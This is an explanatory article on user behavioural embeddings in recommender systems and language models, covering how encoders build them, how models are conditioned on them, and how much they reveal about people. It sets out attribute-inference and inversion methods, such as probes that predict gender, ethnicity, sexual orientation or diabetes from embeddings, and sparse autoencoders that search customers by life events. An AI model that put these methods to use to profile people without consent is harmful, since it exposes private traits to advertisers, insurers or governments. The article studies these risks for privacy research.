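# User behavioural embeddings in large language models: what they reveal about people and how that can be limited

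## What is a user behavioural embedding, and how does it get into a language model?

A user behavioural embedding is a list of numbers computed from a record of what one person has done, such as the films they rated, the songs they skipped, and the shops where they paid by card. Recommender systems, the software behind "you may also like" lists, have used these embeddings for years. More recently, companies and researchers have begun feeding them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that the answers suit the person asking. This raises the privacy question of what somebody could learn about the person from the numbers, or from a model that uses them.

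The encoder is the procedure that turns a user's raw history into a list of numbers, or vector. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) writes this as **e**ᵢ = Emb(Iᵢ), where Iᵢ is everything user i did and Emb is the encoder. The vector normally has the same length whether the person left ten events behind or ten thousand. Its position in the vector space is useful because, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes it, users with similar preferences occupy nearby regions.

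### A worked example

Suppose three people rate four films from 0 to 5. A and B are horror films, and B includes a love story. C is a romantic comedy, and D is a romance with a ghost. One of the three people, Ben, has not seen D.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| Chloe | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Matrix factorisation, one of the oldest encoders, finds a short vector for every person and every film such that their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add) gives the person's rating of the film. In this example, two numbers per vector are enough. Ana gets (2, 1), Ben (2, 0) and Chloe (0, 2), while the films get A = (2, 0), B = (2, 1), C = (0, 2) and D = (1, 2). Ana's rating of B is then 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, which matches her actual rating. Ben's rating of D is missing, so the system predicts it as 2×1 + 0×2 = 2. Real data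 never fit this neatly, so real systems use longer vectors and only approximate the ratings.

Ana and Ben, who both like horror, are 1 unit apart. Chloe is about 2.2 from Ana and 2.8 from Ben. People with similar ratings have vectors that are close together because everyone's ratings are calculated from the same four film vectors. If two people rate the films nearly alike, the difference between their vectors must have a dot product close to zero with every film vector. Since the film vectors point in different directions, this is possible only if the difference is very short.

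The procedure was given no information about horror or romance. Rotating all seven vectors by 45 degrees changes Ana's pair from (2, 1) to about (0.7, 2.1), but every rating and the distances between people stay the same. The individual numbers therefore have no fixed meaning, and the first can't be read as "likes horror".

### Encoders that learn from sequences

Factorisation ignores the order of events. Most current encoders are transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. Developers train them to predict the next event in a person's history from the events before it. No one has to label the data, because the log already contains the next event. To predict well, the network has to build an internal summary of the person's habits, which developers use as the embedding.

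*USER-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design, built at Google, for feeding user embeddings into a language model. Its encoder has six layers and works with vectors of 128 numbers. The encoder receives each film or shop as a set of ID numbers for its name, genre and rating, not as words. It produces one vector per event, and another module then condenses these, so the "user embedding" is a small set of vectors.

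Payment networks have built much larger versions. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder trained at Visa on about six billion transactions that 30 million cardholders made between September 2020 and November 2022. It takes in up to 512 transactions per card, which covers more than two years for most cardholders, and its internal vectors have 256 numbers. For each transaction, it predicts sixteen attributes of the next one, including the amount, city and merchant. It predicts the exact merchant correctly about 14% of the time, in a network of more than 150 million merchants. When used in a separate system for recommending merchants, its embeddings performed 104% better on average than embeddings trained only for that task. The paper leaves connecting the encoder to language models for future work.

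Spotify has gone further in that direction. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder used at the company, a network that compresses its input into a short vector and then rebuilds the input from that vector. Spotify's engineers reuse the vector across many tasks. In a 2025 talk, *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*, Spotify engineer Verma described an architecture that turns listening histories into user vectors and passes them to a language model as context.

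### Three ways into the language model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, often with a few thousand entries. All later layers transform those vectors. A user embedding is also a vector, so the model can process it alongside the token vectors once it is converted to the right size. Making the model's output depend on the embedding in this way is called conditioning.

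The simplest route is a soft token, a vector that goes where a word's vector would go but matches no word. In *Embedding-to-Prefix*, Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025) took embeddings that Spotify already had and trained a small two-layer network to map each one to a single soft token at the front of the prompt. The language model stayed frozen, meaning that training did not change its weights. They tested this on two public datasets and in a production setting for music and podcasts. In *REPREC*, Kavuru, Katariya and colleagues (2026) froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the network connecting them, using six soft tokens and a language model with 3 billion parameters.

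Other designs vary what the soft tokens contain. In *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026), each user has a private table of about 65,000 numbers. What is drawn from the table depends on the question, so one person's soft tokens differ from question to question. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) combines a learned prefix for each user with a second prefix that depends on the query, and trains a small add-on to the model's weights (called LoRA) alongside them. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses one set of soft tokens for everybody and multiplies each token by the corresponding number in the user's vector.

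Ning and colleagues preferred cross-attention, which leaves the text input unchanged. Inside its layers, the language model compares each text position with the user's vectors and adds a weighted mix of those vectors to that position's state. They also tried a version with an adjustable gate in each layer, which started closed. After training, the gates in the upper layers had opened more than those in the lower ones. Cross-attention generally beat soft tokens in their tests. It was clearly better at writing a review of a Google-listed place in the user's style (11.7 against 9.1 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the real review). Soft tokens were slightly better on one task, predicting a user's favourite Amazon category.

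The third route is addition. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, replaced the written instructions in the prompt with learned vectors and added the user's vector to each of them, so the user's vector doesn't lengthen the input. They also encode the user in an unusual way. They show the language model the titles of the items in the user's history, ask it to summarise the person's preferences, and take its internal state at that point instead of letting it write the summary.

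| Design | What the user vector comes from | How it enters | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | item IDs and ratings | cross-attention | tuned in the main results; also tested frozen |
| Huber and colleagues | existing user embeddings | 1 soft token | frozen |
| Kavuru and colleagues | item IDs, up to 50 events | 6 soft tokens | frozen |
| Das and colleagues | conversations | soft tokens that vary with the question | frozen |
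| Zheng and colleagues | item titles | addition to the instruction vectors | adapted once, then frozen |

### Why firms do it, and whether it helps

One reason to use an embedding instead of a written history is that it takes up less of the model's input. In the experiments of Ning and colleagues, a film history written as text took 700 tokens for 50 events and 2,500 for 200, while their design needed 32 in either case. The reported saving of 78.1 times less computation is 2,500 divided by 32. It is an estimate from input length that treats the encoder's own computation as negligible, and no one measured the running time. The saving also depends on dropping the text. Kavuru and colleagues keep a written history next to the soft tokens, and their system answers only 1.06 times faster than a comparable model that uses text alone.

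This approach is also convenient because, as Huber and colleagues point out, large platforms already compute and continuously update these embeddings, so adding a translator takes little extra work. Freezing the language model also keeps behavioural data from altering what it has learned in general.

The third reason is that behaviour contains information that text lacks. A film's title doesn't show which other films the same people watch. Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026) at RBC Borealis, a bank's research laboratory, tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, using embeddings from matrix factorisation. For beauty products on Amazon, their model placed the right next item among its top five 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for SASRec, a conventional recommender. Versions of the model without the embeddings scored about 0.2%, but they are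 a weak comparison because they referred to items by index codes. On music and film data, the best conventional recommenders did better than the model with embeddings.

Ning and colleagues report eight comparisons between their vector-based design and written histories. Their design won six, tied one and lost one, with differences between −8.8% and +16.3%. *UQABench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, reports less favourable results. It introduces a benchmark of 7,192 questions built from the click log of the shopping site Taobao. Each question concerns one user: which of the given items they clicked last, what they will click next, or what their lasting interests are.

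| Input about the user | Average tokens, question included | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 events as text | 1,171 | 53.0 |
| Last 50 events as text | 2,498 | 59.3 |
| One soft token | 133 | 53.9 |
| Sixteen soft tokens, language model also tuned | 148 | 55.0 |

One soft token, computed from up to 512 clicks, worked about as well as the last 20 events written out as text. It did better than 50 written events at predicting the next item and even at naming the items the person had clicked last, but much worse at describing interests (68.7 against 84.3). When Liu and colleagues scaled the encoder from 3 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the overall score rose from 45.3 to 64.9, above that of the 50-event text. Since the encoder can run in advance, a firm can use a larger one without slowing down the model's answers.

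These comparisons don't show whether the model uses information specific to the person or merely benefits from extra trained input. Kavuru and colleagues ran the most informative test of this. Using five categories of Amazon data, they measured how often the model ranked the true next item in its top ten from a sample of candidates. They then replaced the user's soft tokens with either six trained soft tokens that were the same for everybody or soft tokens computed from another randomly chosen user.

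| Category | Text history only | Same tokens for all | Another user's vector | The right user's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.105 | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.450 |
| Sports | 0.090 | 0.366 | 0.284 | 0.407 |
| Toys and games | 0.090 | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.425 |
| Pet supplies | 0.089 | 0.345 | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| Tools and home | 0.085 | 0.283 | 0.278 | 0.319 |

Most of the improvement over text alone, between 84% and 90% depending on the category, comes from tokens that contain nothing about the individual. These shared tokens seem mainly to teach the frozen model the task. Adding the right user's vector improves results by a further 11% on average relative to the shared tokens, which is probably the fairest estimate of the personal part's contribution. Replacing it with a stranger's vector worsens results by 18% on average, but partly because that vector contradicts the written history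 beside it. Both comparisons show that the model uses the personal vector. For privacy, this matters more than the size of the commercial gain, because a model that ignored the vector could not reveal anything from it.

### Behavioural vectors, text vectors and written memories

Two other kinds of personal data often appear in the same discussions, and much of the evidence on attacks concerns them.

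A text embedding is a vector that an encoder computes from a passage of writing, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Some user embeddings are made this way. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, encode the reviews a person wrote, subtract the embeddings of other people's reviews of the same items, and turn the results into soft tokens. Das and colleagues also build their private tables from conversations rather than clicks. A text encoder receives the person's actual words, while an encoder for clicks or payments typically receives only ID numbers, which mean nothing without the catalogue they refer to. An attack that recovers sentences from a text embedding therefore may not work on a vector made from purchases, and an attack on purchases may need that catalogue.

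A written profile or memory describes the person in ordinary language, such as "vegetarian, two children, asks about back pain". The system stores this text and pastes it into the prompt, and anyone can read it if it leaks. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) optimises such summaries as an alternative to vectors. Written memory is also the form most people encounter in practice. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists between sessions.

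Written memories can still work better. Das and colleagues tested their design on multiple-choice questions about users with long chat histories. It scored 48.2%, compared with 53.3% for a model given the full text, but its working memory was 64 times smaller. On a second benchmark, which asks for facts from long conversations, their design scored 33.3% and the full-text model scored 71.1%. This kind of compression appears to preserve a user's tendencies better than specific details, at least for conversations.

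### Three positions for an attacker

How much somebody can learn depends on what they can see. Three positions cover most cases.

The first is vector access. For example, a payment company might send a marketing firm a file every night with one row of 256 numbers per customer and no names or transactions. An analyst at the firm can compare the rows. If she knows the age or gender of some customers from another source (called auxiliary data), she can also look for patterns in the numbers that correlate with it.

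The second is internal access. Suppose a shop rents a language model from a cloud company. The engineer who runs the cloud company's machines may never receive the original embedding, but he can record the soft tokens as they arrive and the activations, which are the intermediate vectors that each layer produces. Researchers study this kind of access by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict a trait from those activations.

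The third is output access. For example, a stranger might message someone's personal AI assistant to arrange a sale or a meeting, and the assistant's model is conditioned on that person's embedding. The stranger sees only the answers, or at most the probabilities the model gave to each word, but chooses the questions and may be able to ask many.

The positions can overlap. The engineer can usually read the answers too, and a company that computes its own embeddings and runs its own model holds all three.

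### The belief that a vector is private

There is some support for the common belief that an embedding protects the person because no human can read it. Ana's pair of numbers contains no film title, and a rotation changes both numbers without changing what the system does. Compression also discards a lot of information. A record of 512 card payments with sixteen varying attributes each has 8,192 values, while the Visa encoder's vectors have 256 numbers. Yeh and colleagues consider it an advantage that other applications can use their embeddings "without requiring access to the raw transaction data", but they do not claim that this makes the embeddings anonymous.

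Kavuru and colleagues are more cautious, warning that representations learned from behaviour may encode individual preferences and that firms using them on customer data would need privacy and access controls. Being unreadable also doesn't provide a guarantee like that of differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system releases. Anyone who believes that an unreadable embedding protects privacy is predicting that the analyst with the vector, the engineer with the activations and the stranger with the answers could say little more about the person than they could have guessed without them.

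## Which personal attributes can be predicted from a user embedding?

An analyst at a marketing firm who has an embedding of 256 numbers for each customer could use attribute inference to predict, for example, which customers are under 30. Attribute inference means using other data about people to predict a trait they did not disclose. It is ordinary statistics, and it works on embeddings much as it does on any other table of numbers.

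### The procedure

To predict a trait, an analyst first collects user vectors that all come from the same encoder. She also needs labels, the true value of the trait for some of the people, usually a minority who disclosed it. She uses the vectors and labels to train a probe, often a logistic regression. This multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled people as well as possible. She then applies the same weights to everyone who did not disclose the trait.

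In the film example, suppose that training on other viewers gave weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0. Ana's vector (2, 1) gives a sum of 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of being under 30. Ben's (2, 0) gives 88% and Chloe's (0, 2) gives 12%. If the company rotates all the vectors by 45 degrees before sending them, the analyst trains on the rotated vectors and gets weights of about 1.4 and 0, with the same three probabilities. She doesn't need to know what any single number means. She has to retrain whenever the company replaces the encoder, because the old weights will not fit the new vectors.

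A user embedding can reveal a trait that was never an input. People of different ages and genders watch, buy and click on somewhat different things, so an encoder that summarises behaviour well enough to predict the next event keeps much of what separates those groups. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* that retraining the recommender from scratch does not remove such a trait, because the training data contain no record of it to delete.

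Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) tried to turn this intuition into a theorem in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. Let v be the outcome to predict, such as whether somebody likes a film, v̂ the prediction, d the trait and p the user's vector. H(v|d) is the uncertainty about v that remains once d is known, and I(a; b) is the information that a and b carry about each other, both in bits. They prove that if I(v; v̂) > H(v|d), then I(v̂; d) > 0, so the predictions contain information about the trait. Since the system computes its predictions from the user's vector, the vector contains at least as much information about the trait as the predictions do (I(p; d) ≥ I(v̂; d)).

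The theorem behind the claim that any meaningful recommender leaks any relevant trait has a much stricter condition than "meaningful" suggests. The recommender must supply more information about a user's preference than the uncertainty that remains once the trait is known. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men like a film, in an audience with equal numbers of each. The uncertainty about whether one viewer likes it is 1 bit, and knowing the viewer's gender only reduces it to 0.97 bits. The theorem then covers only recommenders that supply more than 0.97 of that 1 bit, which means almost perfect ones. For realistic systems, the case that embeddings leak traits depends on measurements.

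Many of the measurements use AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Researchers need the true answers to check a probe, so they test it on people who disclosed the trait and treat them as if they had not. People who actually withhold the trait may behave differently, so the published scores could be too high or too low for them.

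### Facebook Likes and film ratings

The best-known study is by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They built a table of 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 Facebook Likes, with a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They then used singular value decomposition, a close relative of matrix factorisation, to reduce each person's row to 100 numbers. Linear or logistic regression predicted traits from this user embedding, not from the Likes themselves. For sexual orientation, drug use and whether a person's parents had separated, they had fewer labelled users and kept only 30 numbers.

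The AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender and 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men. It was only 0.60 for whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21. Some labels were rough, because the researchers judged ethnicity from profile pictures and took sexual orientation from the profile's "interested in" field.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The predictions relied mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were each only slightly informative. Avoiding obviously revealing pages therefore gives a user little protection. Matz, Menges and colleagues later predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019). The correlation between predicted and actual income was up to 0.43, which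 means the predictions explained at most a little under a fifth of the variation in income.

Research on recommender systems began with films. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender could infer gender from ratings alone, given a relatively small number of users who shared their demographics. Its logistic regression classified 80.2% of users correctly, with an AUC of 0.85, on MovieLens, a public dataset of about a million ratings by 6,040 people. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) repeated the experiment and got 76% and 0.81, though rescaling the ratings brought the accuracy back up to 81%. These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because about 72% of the users are men and a program could match that figure by always answering "male". One classifier in *BlurM(or)e* used only which films a person had rated, ignoring the ratings themselves,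 and still reached an AUC of 0.77, so much of the information lies in the choice of films.

A recommender can also choose its questions to reveal a private trait. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) studied a system that does this by selecting which films new users rate, supposedly to improve its suggestions. They extended matrix factorisation by adding to each rating an adjustment that depends on the film and the user's group. The simplest strategy asks first about the films with the largest gap between the two groups' adjustments. A more elaborate one chooses each film to minimise the expected chance of a wrong guess about the trait, given the earlier answers.

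After 20 films, the elaborate strategy came reasonably close to classifiers that used a person's entire history. The best full-history classifiers reached an AUC of 0.87 for gender and 0.91 for telling adults up to 35 from older ones. The predicted ratings were about as accurate as if the system had asked about films in random order, so users would have little reason to suspect anything. However, this was a simulation, and the system could only ask about films the person had already rated.

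### How much survives compression

Weinsberg and colleagues worked from ratings, while Resheff and colleagues tried to predict gender and age from the user vectors that a standard recommender had computed from MovieLens. With 50 numbers per user, their classifier identified the correct gender for 77.8% of people and the correct age group, out of seven, for 44.9%. Always choosing the largest group would have given 71.7% and 34.7%. With only 10 numbers per user, the results were 77.0% and 41.3%. The two studies used different classifiers, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the vectors seem to have kept most of the gender information in the full ratings.

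Private attributes can leak from embeddings made by more than one kind of encoder. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work in which they leaked from graph-based recommender embeddings and from embeddings transferred between systems.

Developers of encoders often predict personal attributes from user embeddings as a quality check. Much of the recent evidence on leakage therefore comes from work that treats accurate prediction as a good result. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) fits user vectors only to preferences and presents their ability to predict gender and age as a sign that they capture real differences between people. Such tests are routine in banking. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) evaluates its method on public transaction datasets named "Age Prediction" and "Gender Prediction", and also predicts age group and gender on a private dataset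 of millions of bank customers.

### Payments, purchases and apps

In *LATTE*, Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings of card transactions at Sber, a Russian bank. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 for gender and put 66.5% of clients in the right age group. Simple summary statistics of each client's spending, with no neural encoder, gave 0.88 and 62.9%, so these traits are easy to find in payment data. The researchers also had a language model write a short description of each client's behaviour. A classifier that used only these descriptions got 0.64 and 43.2%, so the readable descriptions revealed much less about gender and age than the embeddings did.

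In *Open Banking Foundational Model*, Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025) describe an encoder that the payment company Trustly trained on about 10 million bank accounts in the United States and Canada. They used logistic regression on the embeddings to predict the account holder's gender, age, income, state, city and which of the 50 most common first names they had. They published only relative scores, with 1 for the best of the four methods compared and 0 for the worst, because the real figures might reveal proprietary information. Readers can therefore tell that the encoder predicts gender better than hand-made features do, but not how often its predictions are correct.

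The most open evidence on sensitive traits comes from purchases. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) combines the purchases of 4,248 American customers with their survey answers. Each customer is represented by a vector of 1,619 entries, not compressed by any encoder, which show whether they had ever bought from each product category. Predictions from these vectors had an AUC of 0.91 for identifying women, 0.81 for Black customers and 0.73 for regular smokers.

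For diabetes it was only 0.61, but the survey had asked whether anyone in the household had the condition. Among people who lived alone and did not share their account, it was 0.82. This is probably closer to the risk for an individual, though the group must have been small, since only 516 participants reported diabetes in their household.

Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, used the same Amazon data without training a probe. They gave a language model each person's purchases and asked how likely various traits were. This method needs no labels, but the purchases must be in a form the model can read. The AUC was 0.82 for a recent pregnancy, 0.72 for wheelchair use and 0.60 for diabetes. Predictions of job loss, divorce and smoking were close to chance. The AUC for smoking was 0.52, well below the 0.73 that Berke and colleagues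 got from a trained classifier. The two studies selected their users differently, but labelled examples probably help to find indirect signs of smoking in people who don't buy obvious items such as ashtrays.

A version of this system now profiles tens of millions of a Japanese bank's customers for marketing. Its designers left out sexual orientation on ethical grounds.

An attacker may not need many labels either. In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied AliPay, a payment app that hosts many smaller apps. They considered an employee whose department has no access to personal data but who can see which of the smaller apps people open and what they tap. With labels for 200 users, which such an employee could take from leaked databases, their attack inferred private attributes with over 95.5% accuracy for 16.1% of about 219,000 users. These were the users with the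 highest-confidence predictions, so the figure is little guide to accuracy for the other 84%. The attack used people's usage histories, not stored embeddings. The researchers also read the privacy policies of 31 comparable apps, and only one mentioned collecting records of which smaller apps people use.

Traits that are easy to predict from shopping can be hard to predict from movements. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), classifiers used people's movements to predict whether their income was above the median, with an AUC of 0.71. For gender, age and white-collar work, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.56, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

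### An encoder that groups people by age and region

In all these cases the trait ends up in the data as a by-product. *PANTHER* (2025) describes an encoder at WeChat Pay whose training puts it there deliberately. The encoder learned from 5.3 billion transactions by 38 million users, and it minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) · L_gen + λ · L_CL

The first loss falls when the encoder correctly predicts a person's next payment. The second falls when the vectors of two users who share demographic attributes, such as the same region or ages within two years of each other, move closer together relative to their distances from everyone else. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses. The encoder also receives the user's static attributes as input.

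The engineers trained the system this way because it improved predictions. The system ranked the correct next payment first 22.4% of the time without the demographic profile, 23.5% with it, and 24.5% when training also pulled similar people's embeddings together. An attacker who knew the ages of some users could probably estimate another user's age by averaging the known ages of the users with the closest embeddings. The training objective suggests that embeddings leak personal attributes, but the experiments concern payments, fraud and recommendations and don't measure how much they leak.

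### Strong, weak and untested traits

The table gives AUC unless it says otherwise. A dash means that none of the studies above reports a comparable score.

| Trait | From compressed vectors | From the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.93 (Likes), 0.90 (card payments) | 0.89–0.91 (Amazon), about 0.55 (movements) |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.95 (Likes) | 0.76–0.81 (Amazon) |
| Age | correlation of 0.75 (Likes) | 0.71–0.87 (Amazon), 0.56 (movements) |
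| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 (Likes) | 0.78 (ratings of TV shows) |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 (Likes) | – |
| Gay or straight | 0.88 for men, 0.75 for women (Likes) | – |
| Income above the median | – | 0.71 (movements) |
| Recent pregnancy | – | 0.82 (Amazon) |
| Diabetes | – | 0.60–0.61 (Amazon), 0.82 for people living alone |
| Divorce, job loss | – | about 0.5 (Amazon) |

Gender and ethnicity are the easiest attributes to predict, at least from Likes and purchases, followed closely by age. Divorce and job loss are hard to predict even when the classifier is given every purchase. The scores for religion and sexual orientation come from a single 2013 study of Facebook Likes, and the table has no score for predicting a medical condition from a compressed embedding.

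These gaps exist mainly because researchers test for the traits their datasets record. MovieLens, still the standard dataset for these tests, records gender, age and occupation. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) uses it to infer traits from the films recommended to a person. The best accuracy was 76.4% for gender and 21.4% for occupation, across 21 categories. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) also uses film data, which records gender, birth year and occupation. Gender accuracy on MovieLens has stayed near 80% since 2012, so another result of this kind adds little.

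It is hard to predict whether medical information would survive compression into an embedding. Thousands of films and products are each weakly associated with gender, so an encoder can discard most of the detail and still keep the overall pattern. The clearest signs of diabetes, by contrast, are a few rare purchases. In the data of Berke and colleagues, people who bought a container for used needles had more than seven times the odds of diabetes, and an encoder trained to predict common events might well discard this signal. However, the researchers' diabetes predictions were still improving when they had no more product categories to add, which suggests that weaker signs are spread across many products. Companies also have far more data than they did. The empty cells in the table therefore don't show that embeddings are safe.

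### What a positive prediction is worth

If a trait is rare, a flag from even a good probe is weaker evidence about one person than the probe's score suggests. Suppose that 2% of people have a trait, and that a probe flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 customers, the probe flags 160 of the 200 who have the trait and 980 of the 9,800 who don't. Only 14% of the 1,140 people flagged have the trait.

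The probe's prediction is weak evidence about any one person, because six out of seven flagged people do not have the trait. It is still very useful to somebody who wants to reach or avoid a group. An advertiser who picks 1,140 customers at random would find about 23 people with the trait, while one who uses the probe finds 160, about seven times as many, and misses only 40. The same applies to an insurer looking for expensive patients or a government looking for a religious minority, and neither may care much about the 980 people wrongly flagged. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even an incorrect prediction could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life.

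The example also assumes a very good probe. If the scores of people with and without the trait follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity at 90% specificity corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93, roughly the AUC for predicting gender from Likes. With an AUC of 0.61, as for diabetes in the whole Amazon sample, a probe with the same specificity would flag only about 19% of people with the trait. If 2% of people have the trait, a flagged person would then have a 3.7% chance of having it, a little less than double the 2% base rate.

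## Can an embedding be turned back into what the person did or wrote?

Inversion means reconstructing the input from an embedding, such as the films somebody watched or the message they typed. It can reveal facts that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe reveals only one trait, which the analyst must first think of and find people labelled for. Inversion results differ greatly between embeddings made from behaviour and those made from text.

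### Reading themes from a behavioural vector

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that a user embedding is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions. Each direction stands for a behavioural mode, a type of behaviour such as that of a dog lover or a new parent:

u ≈ Σ wₖdₖ

Here u is the user's vector, dₖ is the direction for mode k, and wₖ is the share of the person's behaviour that belongs to that mode. The weights wₖ add up to 1, and most are zero.

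The formula follows if every event in a person's history comes from one of their modes and the encoder averages the event vectors. Then dₖ is the average vector of the events in mode k. In the film example, if the horror mode means watching A and B equally often, its direction is (2, 0.5), and if the romance mode means watching C and D equally often, its direction is (0.5, 2). Somebody who spends three quarters of their viewing on horror and the rest on romance will have a vector near 0.75 × (2, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.5, 2) = (1.625, 0.875). Anyone who knows the two directions can work back from this vector to the weights. The formula is only approximate for transformers, which do more than average the event vectors.

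An attacker who has nothing but the vectors doesn't know the directions, and there may be more modes than there are numbers in a vector, so the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder can often find them anyway. This small network turns each user's vector into a long list of weights, ŵ = ReLU(Wu + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as û = Dŵ, where each column of D is a candidate direction. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

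‖û − u‖² + λ Σ ŵⱼ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises every weight, so the network represents each person with as few directions as it can. If thousands of people are mixtures of the same modes, directions that match those modes usually give the lowest total of the two terms across all of them. The procedure does not need labelled users.

The directions come without names. To name one, the Amazon researchers gave a language model the histories of some users with a high weight on that direction and some with none, and asked it what the first group had in common. The name then applies to every user in the database, including those whose histories the language model never received.

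Since nobody knows the true modes of real customers, Kozaczuk and colleagues first tested the method on invented ones. They defined 75 modes, assigned between two and six of them to each of 100,000 imaginary shoppers, and had a language model write the purchase histories. They then trained a transformer on these histories and applied the sparse autoencoder to its embeddings of 256 numbers. It recovered 73 of the 75 directions, counting a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to the true one was at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

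It was less accurate for individuals. The average cosine similarity between a person's estimated and true weights was 0.58, while a linear method fitted to the true weights reached 0.78. The test also favours the method being tested, because the researchers simulated the shoppers according to its assumptions.

On real data, the system used the weights to search for people. A language model read a request such as "new parents" and picked the named directions that fitted it, and the system then ranked customers by their weights on those directions. One dataset was Berke and colleagues' public collection of Amazon purchases, with 5,027 customers. Each vector summarised six months of shopping in 128 numbers.

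| What the search looked for | True cases found, compared with a random list | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Life events (became a parent, moved home) | 5.3 times as many | 0.72 |
| Shopping interests (six, such as gardening) | 1.9 times as many | 0.71 |
| Film tastes (32 requests, MovieLens) | 2.4 to 2.5 times as many | 0.69 |

An AUC of about 0.7 is modest, and a probe trained on labelled people would probably do better at any one of these tasks. But the searcher supplied no labels and could type in a new request at once. The search also doesn't need sophisticated tools. On the film data, an ordinary clustering method ranked people about as well as the sparse autoencoder, and on the Amazon data, replacing the commercial language model with a freely downloadable one made little difference.

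The feature names can be misleading. When the researchers looked for the features that best described fans of *Jurassic Park*, one of the top five from the clustering method was named "LGBT romantic comedy and drama". They regard all five as paraphrases of a single comedy theme. A marketing employee who saw that label beside a customer's name could easily conclude something about the customer that the vector does not support.

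### Writing a profile from the vector

A language model can also learn to describe a person directly from their embedding. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system, the Embedding Language Model, built at Google. It takes a vector as a soft token, much like the personalisation systems that Huber and colleagues built at Spotify, but it explains the vector instead of using it for personalisation.

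The user vectors came from matrix factorisation of 25 million film ratings by 162,541 people, with no text involved. For each training example, the researchers gave a larger language model five films that a user had liked and five that the user had disliked, and asked it to describe a person with those tastes in ten bullet points. The Embedding Language Model was then trained to produce this description from the user's vector alone. The first stage of training changed only the adapter, a two-layer network that converts the user's vector into a soft token. The second stage changed the whole language model too. The researchers found that training did not converge without the first stage.

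There is no correct profile to compare the output with, so the researchers scored how consistent it was with the user's behaviour. A separate text-based program ranked a fixed set of films by how well they suited the generated profile. The closer this ranking came to the one implied by the user's ratings, the higher the score. The researchers also tested vectors halfway between two users. The Embedding Language Model's profiles of these imaginary people were more consistent than GPT-4's, which was given written profiles of both users and told to blend them. The researchers checked film descriptions more directly, by embedding the generated text and comparing the result with the original film vector. The cosine similarity was between 0.77 and 0.96, depending on the task.

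The user profiles are less trustworthy than they sound. A language model guessed each training example from ten films, so a model that learned them perfectly would still only reproduce guesses. The profiles are scored on how well they predict film preferences, so a false statement about the person's life need not lower the score.

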